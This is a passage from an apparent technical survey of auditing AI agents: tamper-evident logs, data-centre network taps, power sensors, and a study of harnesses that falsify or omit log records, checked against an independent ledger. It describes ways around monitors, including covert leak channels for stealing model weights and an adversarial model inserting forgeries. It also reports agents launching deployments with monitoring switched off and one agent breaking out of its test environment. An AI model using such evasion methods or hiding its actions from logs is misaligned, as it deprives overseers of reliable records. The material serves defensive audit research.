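$$r = (g^k \bmod p) \bmod q$$

where $g$, $p$ and $q$ are public. The sensor's builders agree in advance that ten particular bits of $r$ will give the silo's number. The sensor then tries one $k$ after another until those bits come out right, which takes 1,024 attempts on average. The signature is valid and looks random to everyone else. Simmons called such hidden paths *subliminal channels*. They could have shown the Soviet Union which 100 silos to attack.

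The two countries never used the scheme. The remedy is to sign with a deterministic method such as RSA, so the device has no random number to choose. An operator who lets an outside auditor install a signing recorder next to its agents has the same reason to insist on deterministic signing, since a rigged recorder could leak customers' data through its signatures a few bits at a time.

### A network tap on a data centre

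*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies the demands of treaty verification to AI. Suppose two states agree to limit what they do with AI, and each declares the work its data centres do. An auditor wants to know whether a data centre is also doing undeclared work, but the operator doesn't want the auditor to read its customers' messages or copy its models.

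Their paper, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes a Secure Gateway Device that hashes everything entering or leaving the data centre and gives the auditor only the hashes. The auditor can later pick a hash and demand the data it was computed from. The operator sends the data to a separate secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that it produces the same traffic, without showing the auditor the contents.

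A customer's request would take this route:

1. It arrives encrypted at the router that connects the data centre to the outside world.
2. A gateway inside the building removes the encryption.
3. The request passes through the Secure Gateway Device.
4. The internal network carries it to the AI chips, and the reply returns the same way.

This design requires taps on every link to the outside, but not on the links between the chips. It therefore aims to stop the results of secret work from leaving the building, but doesn't stop the work itself. If the data centre encrypts its internal traffic, the device hashes the encrypted version, and the operator has to store the keys so that the facility can decrypt it later.

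Inside the device, a component called an *active warden* first cleans up the traffic leaving the data centre. Each network packet has a header with fields that the sender can fill fairly freely. Choosing port number 5000 instead of 5001, for example, could signal one bit to an accomplice. The warden overwrites these fields with random values and sets unused padding to zero. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could carry a message too. A separate processor hashes the contents of the packets, without the headers, and sends the hashes to the auditor over a separate fibre.

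Neither side wants to trust a processor that the other could have rigged. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, who concluded that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The design by Cankaya and colleagues avoids this problem with *passive optical splitters*, which contain no processor or software and divide the light in a fibre into two copies. Combined with isolators, which let light through in only one direction, a splitter lets one side watch a link without being able to interfere with it.

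| Part of the device | Possible cheating | How the other side can check |
|---|---|---|
| Hash processor, on which the auditor relies | It sends the auditor customers' data along with the hashes | A splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent, and the operator recomputes the hashes |
| Re-timer, with which the operator evens out the timing of the hashes | It alters hashes on their way to the auditor | A splitter behind the re-timer lets the auditor's hash processor compare what came out |
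| Random numbers for the headers | Either side picks numbers that carry a message | Both sides commit to a number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two |
| Active warden | It writes other values than the agreed ones | Both sides watch its output through splitters |

The random numbers come from a *coin-flip protocol*. The operator picks a number $a$ and the auditor picks $b$. Both commit to their numbers, for instance by sending hashes of them, before either reveals one. The device uses $a \oplus b$, which has a 1 in each bit position where the two numbers differ and a 0 elsewhere. If at least one side chose at random, the result is random, and neither side can steer it.

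### Storage, leaks and the sealed building

To estimate the storage, the team took a data centre with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second (a token is a word or part of a word). They assumed the most wasteful case, in which each token leaves in its own packet, wrapped in about 200 bytes of formatting, and gets its own 32-byte hash. For one year, or about 31.5 million seconds, this gives

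$$2 \times 10^8 \times 200 \times 3.15 \times 10^7 \approx 1.26 \times 10^{18} \text{ bytes}$$

for the operator, who has to keep the full text, and

$$2 \times 10^8 \times 32 \times 3.15 \times 10^7 \approx 2.0 \times 10^{17} \text{ bytes}$$

for the auditor. These are 1,260 and 200 petabytes. The operator would need 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes each, which at €500 apiece cost €22.5 million, less than 1% of the price of such a data centre. That pays for one copy on bare drives, without servers, electricity or backups. On the other hand, hashing 100 packets together would reduce the auditor's share from 200 petabytes to 2.

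Hashing packets together also protects customers' privacy. A model may have a vocabulary of only 200,000 tokens, so if a packet holds one token and its formatting is predictable, an auditor could identify the token by hashing every possible packet and looking for a match in the list. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet or having each hash cover many packets.

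The design works only if all data leaving the building passes through the tap. Someone has to watch the building to make sure the operator doesn't lay another cable, and the paper leaves this monitoring to others. It also lists radio signals, signals sent along power lines and heat as possible ways around the tap.

The largest leak the team found passes through the device in ordinary-looking answers. Repeating a model's computation doesn't always give exactly the same output, so the checking facility has to tolerate small deviations, and an operator can hide data in them. At 0.1 bits per token, a fully used data centre with 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a stolen one-terabyte model in less than three days. Faking hardware failures would leak only about 1,000 bits a day. Making the computation exactly repeatable would prevent most of the larger leak, and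 the team cites recent work suggesting that this is becoming practical.

Nobody has built the Secure Gateway Device. The team's software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries about 2,500 times as much, at 100 gigabits per second. They point out that other groups have built the individual parts to run at such speeds, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

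For the agent that repaired a program and updated a database, such a tap would cover the same traffic as the proxy, but an outsider would hold the hashes. If the model ran in a tapped data centre and the operator later changed exit code 1 to 0 in its log, the altered log would contradict one of those hashes, provided the data centre had kept the text. However, the hashes would belong to an auditor appointed under a treaty, who may have no reason to help a customer with a complaint.

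### Power, heat and electromagnetic fields

Other sensors don't need access to the data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, one of which uses analogue sensors such as power meters. The operator declares what work its chips did. Inspectors repeat parts of that work on chips that both sides trust, to confirm that it was genuine. They then compare the computing needed for all the declared work with the total they infer from the power readings. If the chips used much more electricity than the declared work explains, the operator left something out.

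Temperature sensors could support the same kind of check because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. An electromagnetic sensor could pick up the fields a chip or cable gives off when circuits switch.

| Sensor | What it could contradict in a declared log | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter | An idle period during which the machines drew full power, or a long test run during which they drew almost none | Which program ran, and for whom |
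| Temperature sensor | The same, but over minutes, since metal and air warm up slowly | Short jobs, and changes masked by the cooling system |
| Electromagnetic sensor | A claim that a particular chip or cable was inactive | The content of the work, and weak signals among many machines |

Power readings are too coarse to answer most questions about an agent. A test run that ends with exit code 1 uses about as much electricity as one that ends with 0, and changing the wrong database row takes no more power than changing the right one. A chip that runs a language model may also serve many customers at once, and a meter can't separate their usage. However, the meter could expose a harness that recorded a twenty-minute test when no test ran.

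Because readings fluctuate, inspectors have to decide how large a discrepancy should trigger an alarm. Suppose a hypothetical server draws 10,000 watts, with random errors that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of 200 watts, and inspectors compare the reading with the declared work once a minute. An alarm set at 600 watts above the expected value will go off by chance about twice a day. Raising the threshold to 800 watts reduces false alarms to about one every three weeks, but an undeclared job that draws 500 watts will then trigger the alarm in only 7% of readings, down from 31%.

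Averaging helps against long jobs. Over 60 readings the random error shrinks to

$$\frac{200}{\sqrt{60}} \approx 26 \text{ watts}$$

if the errors are independent, so an extra 500 watts for an hour would be obvious. A job that lasts a few seconds would still disappear in the noise. Nor does averaging help if the expected value itself is wrong. If the inspectors overestimate the power needed for the declared work by 5%, the operator gains 500 watts of cover that no number of readings will remove.

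Baker and colleagues list that estimate among the unsolved problems, along with designing suitable sensors and enclosures and detecting programs written to fool a partial rerun of the work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider it "likely difficult" to tell from power use what kind of work chips are doing when a state is trying to hide it. They think it could become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, which would let them learn the power-use patterns of known jobs. An operator trying to win a commercial dispute probably has fewer means of deceiving a meter than a state does, but such disputes are more likely to depend on a single action that the meter can't distinguish.

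### Sensors that send evidence to a ledger

A power reading can be altered on its way to the inspectors. *Proof of Authenticity of General IoT Information with Tamper-Evident Sensors and Blockchain* (Saito, 2025) describes a way to protect sensor data that pass through cloud services the user has no reason to trust. When a cloud service requests a reading, the sensor signs and returns it, and at the same time sends a hash to a separate service, which anchors the hash on a blockchain. If the cloud service passes on a different value, the user can see that it doesn't match.

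Sensors in the field often lose their connection, and in an ordinary hash chain one missing reading breaks the link to all earlier readings. Saito therefore stores two earlier hashes in each reading. Reading 4 might hold the hashes of readings 3 and 1, so if readings 2 and 3 go missing, it still links to reading 1. A second link that reaches back $a$ steps can bridge up to $a - 1$ lost readings in a row.

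For a continuous stream of data, the sensor signs and anchors only occasional checkpoints. Saito simulated 10,000 readings and randomly removed up to half of them. Links that went back three to ten steps were enough for most patterns of loss, and longer links added little. Agent logs could use the same method where records reach the reader over an unreliable connection.

Saito admits that the method verifies the reported data, not the behaviour of the device. He assumes that any tampering with the sensor will show, and suggests physically unclonable functions (PUFs) as a promising way to ensure this. His simulation and prototype software tested how well the records survive data loss, but not whether anyone could open, copy or fool a real sensor.

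### Cryptographic logs and sensors compared

| | Cryptographic log | Sensor authentication |
|---|---|---|
| What the reader trusts | The hash function, the secrecy of the keys and whoever holds the head | The device, its builder, its enclosure and its inspectors |
| What a check detects | Changes to a record after the writer sealed or anchored it | An opened or swapped device, or physical activity that contradicts a declared log |
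| Type of match | Exact, so a single changed bit fails the check | Exact for signatures, but within a threshold for PUF patterns and power readings |
| False alarms | Rare, and mostly due to changed formats or damaged storage | Regular, at a rate that depends on the threshold |
| Replay | A counter or a fresh random number exposes an old record | The same works for old data, but not for an old physical signal played to the sensor again |
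| Cost | Usually well under a millisecond and a few hundred bytes per record | Hardware, installation and repeated inspections |
| Repair after compromise | Revoke the key and issue a new one; records anchored before the theft keep their value | Replace the device, perhaps by drilling through concrete, and doubt every reading since the last sound inspection |

The best argument for sensors is that an operator can invent an entire run. It can record tool calls that never happened, chain the entries correctly and anchor the head within a minute, and the log will pass every check. Faking sensor evidence for the same run can take nearly as many resources as doing the work, because the operator would have to make the machines draw the right amount of power at the right time or send matching traffic through a tap that someone else monitors.

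Those who prefer cryptography can reply that most agent actions leave no distinctive physical trace, so a sensor often provides no evidence about the disputed action. Sensors also require the reader to trust a factory and a team of inspectors, which are harder to check than a hash. This reply seems stronger than the case for sensors in disputes between a company and its customers. Sensors make more sense between states that disagree about how thousands of chips were used and can afford to send inspectors.

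Designers usually combine physical sensors with cryptography, because anyone could have typed a sensor reading that no key or hash protects. In Simmons's design, the concrete protected the key, which in turn protected the data in the cable. Cankaya and colleagues use splitters to make sure that the hashes are right, and the hashes keep the operator from changing its account later. A company could likewise keep its detailed harness log and add a signed power reading from the machine that runs the tests. The reading wouldn't confirm the exit code, but it would make an invented test run much harder to pass off as real.

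Baker and colleagues hope that their six layers will be largely independent, so that each could verify compliance on its own. Anderson gives a reason for caution by describing a case in which five separate checks all failed. In 2007, a US Air Force plane took off from North Dakota with six live nuclear warheads that the crew believed were dummies. Some staff had skipped their checks and others had done them carelessly. The warheads then sat unguarded on a runway in Louisiana for nine hours.

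## Does an intact log show what happened?

A log can pass every check and still be wrong, because seals and witnesses reveal only changes made after the harness wrote a record. People who seal logs and people who want a second writer disagree about how much this matters.

### The case for sealing early

Those who favour seals point out that disputes usually begin after the run. When the tests fail, the operator doesn't know that a customer will complain a week later, or which record will matter to the complaint. If the harness records what it observes and the log's head is sent outside the operator's control that evening, the operator can no longer tailor the log to the dispute. The operator could still have falsified records on the day of the run, but would have had to guess which falsehood would be useful later.

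A seal also limits the damage an intruder can do. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) describes SealFS, which offers the forward integrity explained earlier. With XLog, presented in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025), an auditor can still identify the genuine records before the first change, so one forged record doesn't discredit the whole log. An IETF working-group draft from September, quoted in Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), also requires audit records to be tamper-evident.

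### Two histories, one log

Seals protect whatever the writer put in the log, including any errors. *Bounded Loops* (2026) presents a hash-chained ledger of automated checks on agents' work, and concedes that a check may pass defective work, leaving a run that is "ledger-supported and wrong". Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, argue that an agent's own records can be useful but cannot, by themselves, give a third party evidence that nobody can later disown. They want tools and services to keep records too, showing each request as it arrived rather than as the agent reported it.

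Zhao proves the objection by comparing two versions of the same month. In one, an agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the other, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of its log. The log, its hashes and its signatures are identical in both versions. Anyone who reads only the log must therefore reach the same verdict in both, and the only verdict that is correct in both is that the log doesn't settle whether the agent sent an unapproved email.

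Zhao's model covers only omissions, because it assumes that the agent and the team running it never record an action that didn't happen. But the same reasoning applies to a false exit code. A harness that records a failed test as a success can produce exactly the same log as a harness that correctly records a passing test.

The proof does not show how often harnesses write false or incomplete logs, or whether a careful reader would notice. Dai and colleagues tested both in *Hearsay*, a preprint first posted in September 2026 and later revised. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's own account of its conduct does not prove what it did.

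### An audit of sixteen frameworks

The team first searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a log that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. None of them keeps one, and thirteen have nothing similar. The other three keep an append-only log, and one of these computes a checksum over its own entries.

These frameworks also fall short of what people who favour seals would want. When the team graded the session logs on a finer scale, it found that fourteen of the sixteen either kept no durable log or rewrote or deleted it in normal operation.

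Claude Sonnet 5, a language model, did most of the reading. It judged each framework three times and had to quote a file and line as evidence, and the majority verdict counted. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and gave the remaining framework partial credit. Two people rechecked 33 of the audit's verdicts on other properties and agreed with the model on 26, one fewer than they needed to meet the team's 80% minimum. None of those 33 concerned tamper evidence, so the main finding depends only on the models' verdicts, although anyone can look up the lines they quoted. The sample is mostly programming agents with public source code. It does not include closed products such as Claude Code, and four of its projects were nearly dormant.

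### Logs that were false when written

Next, Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of aider, a programming agent, and made the harness falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs, the harness left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a closing paragraph that the model had not written, saying that all the tests had been rerun and had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs. This was to be expected, because the chain covers whatever the harness writes, so the test illustrates the objection more than it adds evidence for it.

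The more informative case came from an unmodified harness. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. If a reply contains several, it rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. When the team ran it with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%) were missing from the logs, affecting 19 of 28 runs. Of the missing calls, 21 were in replies that contained several calls, 14 had an extra argument that the harness rejects, and two remain unexplained.

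SWE-agent never carried out the calls it rejected, so leaving them out of the logs wouldn't mislead anyone about what happened to the files. But it would mislead someone who wanted to know what the model had tried to do, which matters a great deal after an incident. A seal over these logs would also have verified, despite the missing calls.

Misleading logs were common in SWE-agent and rare in the other four harnesses. The team compared 365 unaltered logs from all five harnesses with an outside log and judged 33 misleading, 31 of which came from SWE-agent.

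### How often readers notice an altered log

To test whether a careful reader could spot a false log without cryptography, the team ran the five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, each for at most seven minutes. Eight tasks reproduce failures from production systems, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real software faults. The team then copied 115 of the logs and made one change in each copy, either removing or rewriting something or adding something that never happened.

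Three language models judged both versions of every log, in separate sessions and without knowing which version was which. A group of twenty people did the same, with three of them reading each version and the majority deciding. The last three columns of the table break down the first column by type of alteration.

| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Clean logs called altered | Omissions noticed | Rewrites noticed | Inventions noticed |
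|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 39% | 39% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% | 83% | 79% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 22% | 46% | 80% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% | 35% | 25% | 46% |

Gemini flagged 85% of the altered logs, but its alarms are unreliable because it also flagged about two in five clean logs. If an auditor had 1,000 logs and 50 had been altered, Gemini would flag about 43 altered logs and 396 clean ones at these rates, so only about one in ten of its alarms would be correct. Claude Sonnet 5 would flag about 24 altered logs and 49 clean ones. About a third of its alarms would be correct, but it would miss about half of the altered logs.

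The team had made the alterations hard to spot by improving the script that produced them until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, could no longer reliably pick the altered one. Readers would probably catch more of the clumsy forgeries that a hurried employee might make. The placeholders that the team had inserted to shorten long logs also raised Gemini's false-alarm rate by about ten percentage points.

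Omissions made while the harness was running were even harder to detect. The team asked two of the models directly whether aider's logs were faithful accounts, and neither could tell logs with a missing reply from faithful ones. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected 8 of those 14 and 11 of 14 faithful ones.

The invented paragraph was easier to detect because it mentioned a test run for which the log contained no output. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected all 14 logs that contained it. However, when the team had only asked what happened in the run, the model quoted the paragraph as the agent's own report every time. An auditor who isn't already suspicious may do the same.

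Reading a log is still useful. The three models correctly named the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the log, compared with at most 17% when they had only the final code. But they overestimated how well the log supported their answers. The share of quotations that each model labelled as resting on something other than the agent's own words was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share found by a mechanical count.

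### Reconciliation step by step

Dai and colleagues propose reconciling the harness's log with a second log, which they call the ledger, written by recorders that the harness doesn't control. This closely resembles the paired records of PeerReview but doesn't require the harness's cooperation, because the recorders sit at the two boundaries that no harness can avoid: its model calls and its actions on the machine.

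1. A proxy copies every request the harness sends to the model and every reply. On the machine itself, another recorder logs each process that starts, each file that changes and, in later versions, each exit code. The entries form hash chains, and a public service timestamps the latest hash.
2. After the run, a script divides the harness's log into pieces. A piece is one passage of the agent's text, the arguments of one tool call, or the output of one tool.
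3. The *omission check* takes each piece of model traffic in the ledger and looks for it in the harness's log. If it isn't there, the harness left it out.
4. The *invention check* takes each piece of the harness's log and looks for the same text in the ledger. If it isn't there, the harness made it up or changed it.
5. The script discards findings that fall under a short list of exemptions, which cover text that a harness may legitimately log without sending it to the model.

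Suppose the harness in the five-event example leaves out the model's request to change the database row and adds a message in which the model first asks the user for permission. The omission check finds that the request is in the ledger but missing from the harness's log. The invention check finds that the ledger has no record of the permission message in that log.

Zhao explains that financial auditors also check both *occurrence*, meaning that recorded events happened, and *completeness*, meaning that every event has a record. To test completeness, they start from outside sources, such as confirmations from third parties, and trace them into the company's books.

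The most common exemption is for the last tool output of a run. The run often ends before the harness sends that output back to the model, so the proxy never receives it and the invention check would otherwise flag it. Exemptions depend on a piece's position and how the log is built, never on particular words. The team drafted an exemption for aider's standard error messages but replaced it before use, because a forger could have used the same words to get an invention exempted.

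A script compares the ledger with the harness's log because the models named the fault no more often when the team gave them both logs than when they had only the harness's log.

### Missed alterations and false alarms

The team tested the two checks under increasingly realistic conditions. The last column covers only the invention check.

| Test | Alterations found | Clean logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
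| Aider writing falsely | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Runs with Claude Sonnet 5, on which the team developed the rules | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| Runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, new to the rules | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand, 1 of 115 with later ones |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses with GPT-5.5, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

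The 109 alterations found in the DeepSeek runs were 43 of the 44 omissions, all 28 rewrites and 38 of the 43 inventions. But with the exemptions the team had named beforehand, the invention check also flagged almost a third of the clean logs, mostly because of final tool outputs. The team then extended the exemption for these outputs to more log formats and added another exemption, which left one false alarm. An auditor in a dispute can't choose exemptions after reading the log, because they could make the check miss a forgery.

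For the GPT-5.5 runs, the team therefore committed every rule and exemption before the first run. The checks found 64 of 66 alterations, and the invention check flagged none of the 84 clean logs. The omission check reported missing tool calls in 15 of those logs, all of them SWE-agent logs that really lacked them.

A check that never flags anything would also pass every clean log. To rule this out, the team compared 199 clean logs from the last two sets of runs with the ledger of the wrong run, and the invention check flagged all of them.

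The last row of the table includes five omissions that the scoring script missed. The team had finalized the script in advance, but it couldn't properly read the database export of one harness, opencode, and found only 3 of that harness's 8 omissions. The team found the other five by decoding the export afterwards. Without them, the result is 47 of 56.

The team also had a language model try to defeat the invention check. The model was given the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and tried to insert one invention into each of 50 logs. The check caught all newly written text but missed genuine sentences reused from the same log, because it tested only whether the ledger contained the text. The team changed the check so that each ledger entry could support the same words only once, and closed a remaining gap with one more line of code. The attacker then failed on all 50 logs of a second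 round. However, the stricter check wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from one harness.

Correctly finding that two records disagree may not explain why they do. In a teaching example by Zhao, a company's mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, while the agent's signed log passes verification but contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth email by another route, the log may have lost the record, or an employee may have used the same account. Zhao leaves the case undecided until another record identifies the sender.

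### The provider's copies

Dai and colleagues assume that the operator is honest. The operator also runs the ledger, so a dishonest one could rewrite both logs to agree. This is a fair reason to seal the ledger with hash chains and a timestamp of its own. Those protections catch later edits, but not false entries that the operator supplies from the start.

The model provider also stores a copy of the model traffic, which the operator can't change. After the GPT-5.5 runs in the main test, the team retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls, and every one matched the ledger byte for byte. The two checks also gave the same results on those copies. A customer who obtained the provider's copies could therefore check the operator's log without trusting the ledger.

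Checking a log against the provider's stored copies won't always work. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, though all 426 matched. The provider may also be a party to the dispute. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI both ran the agents and supplied their models, so its copies would not have been independent evidence. And no provider holds the exit codes of programs on the operator's machine.

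### A harness that also lies to the model

Exit codes matter most when the harness gives the model the same false result that it writes in its log. The team created this case by altering another harness, mini-swe-agent. When a test failed, the altered harness replaced the output with a passing summary and changed the exit code to 0 before passing the result to the model and the log.

The proxy copies such a falsehood accurately, so the invention check finds the same text in the ledger and flags nothing. Only the operating-system recorder still has the real exit code. The team therefore added a check that compares the exit code in the harness's log with the one the operating-system recorder recorded. The check also flags any step that reports a successful test when the test program ended with an error.

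The altered harness had a failing result to falsify in 11 of 14 runs, and the exit-code check caught all 11. The check raised no alarm on 14 normal runs. The model repaired the program in 12 of the 14 runs with the altered harness, even though every test result it saw showed no problem.

The other two runs show how a second log can mislead a reader. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly concluded from the harness's log alone that the fault was still there, but when it also had the ledger, it concluded both times that the agent had fixed it. Two runs are very few, but the danger is plausible, since a reader who finds the same claim in two logs may not realise that one recorder copied it from the other.

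### Limits of the evidence

The evidence clearly favours using a second recorder to check whether an intact log is true. It is less clear that reconciling the two records would work as well outside the laboratory.

All the runs lasted seven minutes or less. Production agents may work for days, start other agents and shorten their own history, and each of these creates more legitimate reasons for a harness's log to differ from the ledger. There were also no false alarms in 140 clean logs, but if the logs were independent samples, a true false-alarm rate of about 2% would still produce that result one time in twenty. At that rate, a company with 10,000 logs a day would have to investigate about 200 false alarms daily.

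The study covers five harnesses, all used for programming, and each log format needed its own rule of 15 to 26 lines. A new version of a harness may need a new rule, and whoever writes that rule decides what counts as a discrepancy.

The same team also ran the agents, kept the ledger, made the alterations and wrote the checks. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the team confined the harness to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, so the harness couldn't reach the model by another route. An agent that browses the web or calls dozens of outside services needs more exits, and the operator would have to put a recorder at each one.

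The ledger still can't fully verify the final tool output. It holds the output's exit code but not its text, because the model never receives that text. If an agent's last step is a test run in which three tests fail, the harness could change which three tests the output names without contradicting the ledger. In the main GPT-5.5 test, the checks missed only one rewrite, which changed a final output in this way, from a failure to a pass. A recorder that stored what each process printed would fix this, but it would need more space. The team's ledger already used 2.78 times as much storage as the logs it checked, although careful storage could reduce that to 1.08 times.

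The study also can't show how common deliberate falsehoods are, because the team made all of them itself. The only faults the team found in unaltered logs were design flaws. If most dishonest operators edit their logs after a complaint arrives, a seal with an outside witness would stop most of them, and the expense of a second recorder would be harder to justify.

### A replication that would settle the dispute

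A convincing replication would need a different research group and a ledger held by someone other than the operator. The group should test agents, including closed commercial products, that work for hours on varied tasks, and it should publish its rules and exemptions before the first run. It should then alter some logs during the run and others a week later, and give every log to three auditors. The first would have only the seal, the second would also have a head held by a witness, and the third would have both of these and the ledger. Reporting each auditor's missed alterations and false alarms would show what the witnessed head and the ledger each add.

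Zhao outlines a related test that the paper's team has not yet run. It starts with known violations and a complete set of reference records. The testers then delete fields, whole records or the independent log, and re-sign the shortened log. They measure how often an auditor reaches the right verdict, how often the auditor correctly says the evidence is insufficient, how often the auditor wrongly accuses the operator, and how long each check takes.

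Operators could hardly justify offering a sealed log alone if the auditor with the ledger still caught most falsehoods written during the run and raised few enough false alarms for a person to investigate. Hundreds of innocent mismatches in long runs would greatly strengthen the case for sealing early and relying on other evidence for the rest.

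## Can anyone tell that an action was never recorded?

Reconciliation finds a missing record only if another recorder logged the same event. Dai and colleagues could show that SWE-agent had left out 37 tool calls because their proxy had copied them. If no recorder logs an action, the logs look the same as if the action had never happened.

Some tamper-evident logs aren't designed to provide *completeness*, the property that every action of a stated kind has a record. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude it from the goals of their Agent Flight Recorder, which guarantees the integrity of the events it records but not that all events reach it.

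### Removed records and records that nobody made

Suppose the harness numbers the five event records 1 to 5, and someone later deletes records 3 and 4, which cover the database change. The remaining numbers are 1, 2 and 5, so a reader can see that two records are missing. The person could renumber the last record and repair the hash chain, but a witness who had received the head and the count of five would still notice the deletion.

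Suppose the harness changes the database row without recording it. It numbers its other three records 1, 2 and 3, and the witness receives a count of three. The sequence has no gap, because the counter goes up once per record, not once per action.

A *heartbeat* is a record that a recorder writes at fixed intervals, even when nothing happens, to show that it is still running. At one heartbeat a minute, a witness should receive 1,440 a day. If the operator switches the recorder off for ten minutes, about ten will be missing. If the recorder didn't send heartbeats, the same gap might look like the agent had been idle.

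A gap in the recorder's heartbeats shows when they stopped, but not why. A hardware failure could be the cause. Based on Meta's training of Llama 3, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. They suggest looking for suspicious failure rates, and an auditor could also look for suspicious rates of missing heartbeats. But as long as the recorder is running, its heartbeats arrive on time no matter how many actions bypass it.

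### A deletion that no recorder sees

Suppose the agent started a background job during an earlier task, on a second server that has no recorder. While the agent is repairing the program and updating the database, this job deletes a customer's backup file from a storage service. The harness doesn't carry out the deletion, and the job sends no model traffic through the proxy. The operating-system recorder runs on a different machine, and the database service isn't involved.

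| Check | Result after the deletion |
|---|---|
| Recompute the harness's hash chain | Valid, ending in $h_5$ |
| Look for gaps in the sequence numbers | None, from 1 to 5 |
| Look for missing heartbeats | None |
| Compare the head with the witness's copy | They match |
| Look for the harness's $h_3$ in the database's log and the database's $g_2$ in the harness's log | Both are there |
| Compare the two records of call 0417 | They match |
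| Reconcile the harness's log with the other three | Nothing missing in either direction |

Every result would be the same if the backup file were still there. Zhao's argument about the unrecorded third email therefore applies to any number of logs, as long as no recorder observes the path the agent used. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as reconstructing behaviour from trustworthy evidence, and these logs contain no evidence of the deletion.

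OpenAI has seen several cases in which an agent launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off while the agent itself was still monitored, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

### Leaving the agent only one way out

An operator can try to prevent such cases by forcing all of the agent's traffic through a gateway that logs every request. The operator blocks every other network connection from the agent's machines and gives the passwords for outside services to the gateway instead of the agent. If the second server were also behind the gateway, the background job could not delete the backup without sending a request that the gateway would log.

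The gateway must also be able to read the traffic, or it will log an encrypted connection but not the deletion. Even then, it doesn't record changes that stay on the agent's machine, such as edits to local files.

The hardest part is making sure that there is only one way out. The agent that attacked Hugging Face began by breaking out of its test environment. Cankaya and colleagues, whose network tap for data centres relies on the same assumption, think that trying to stop every bit from escaping is probably futile. They can accept small leaks because almost any useful result of a large computation is far too big to get out that way.

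A disputed action by an agent may involve very little data. By one estimate, faked hardware failures could leak 1,000 bits a day, or 125 bytes, which is enough for a bank account number and an amount.

### Checking that nobody has replaced the gateway

An operator who runs the gateway could replace its program with one that skips some requests. *Remote attestation* is a way to detect this, using a statement signed by hardware about which code is running. It relies on a chip that contains a private key $sk$ whose public half the chip's maker vouches for. In outline, it works like this:

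1. When the gateway starts, the chip hashes its program, which gives $c = H(\text{program})$.
2. The gateway creates a new key pair for signing its log and keeps the private key in protected memory. Call the public key $pk_{\log}$.
3. The auditor sends a random number $n$ that nobody has used before.
4. The chip returns the signature $\mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(n \mathbin{\Vert} c \mathbin{\Vert} pk_{\log})$.
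5. The auditor checks the signature and compares $c$ with the hash of a program that they have inspected.

The random number stops the operator from replaying an old statement. Including $pk_{\log}$ ties the log to the inspected program. Without it, the operator could have a genuine gateway answer the auditor while a different one wrote the log.

The auditor still has to trust the chip's maker. Cankaya and colleagues warn that nobody can patch flaws planted in a chip's design or manufacture once the chip is in use. The hash also has to cover the gateway's settings, since a genuine program could be set not to log certain addresses. Attestation can't show that the agent has no route around the gateway, so it is useful only with a closed network.

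Auditors have begun to use attestation on AI systems to protect secrets while testing a model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google never saw, without access to the model's weights. Hardware attestation helped to keep each side's material hidden, but Google remained part of the trust chain. Such a test is easier to define than the task of recording everything a working agent does.

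### Asking the services at the other end

In the example, the storage service probably has a record of the deletion. If it gives the customer a list of every request it accepted from the operator's account, the customer can look each one up in the harness's log and see that the deletion is missing.

This works only if the service keeps such a list and will share it. Signed receipts like Sello's would make the list harder to dispute, but no service issues them yet. The customer also has to know which services to ask, and the service has to recognise the request as the operator's. If the background job used someone else's account, the deletion would not appear under the operator's name.

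The service could also make omissions visible in the harness's log by accepting a request only if its number is one higher than that of the last accepted request. The harness would have to store these numbers in its records. If it left out request 17, its log would jump from 16 to 18, revealing an action without a record. The harness could still hide the most recent requests until someone asked the service for its latest number.

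### Comparing the log with balances and files

Some actions leave a lasting change that an auditor can check even if nobody recorded the action. For a bank account, the opening balance plus all the changes in the log should equal the closing balance:

$$S_{\text{end}} = S_{\text{start}} + \sum_i \Delta_i$$

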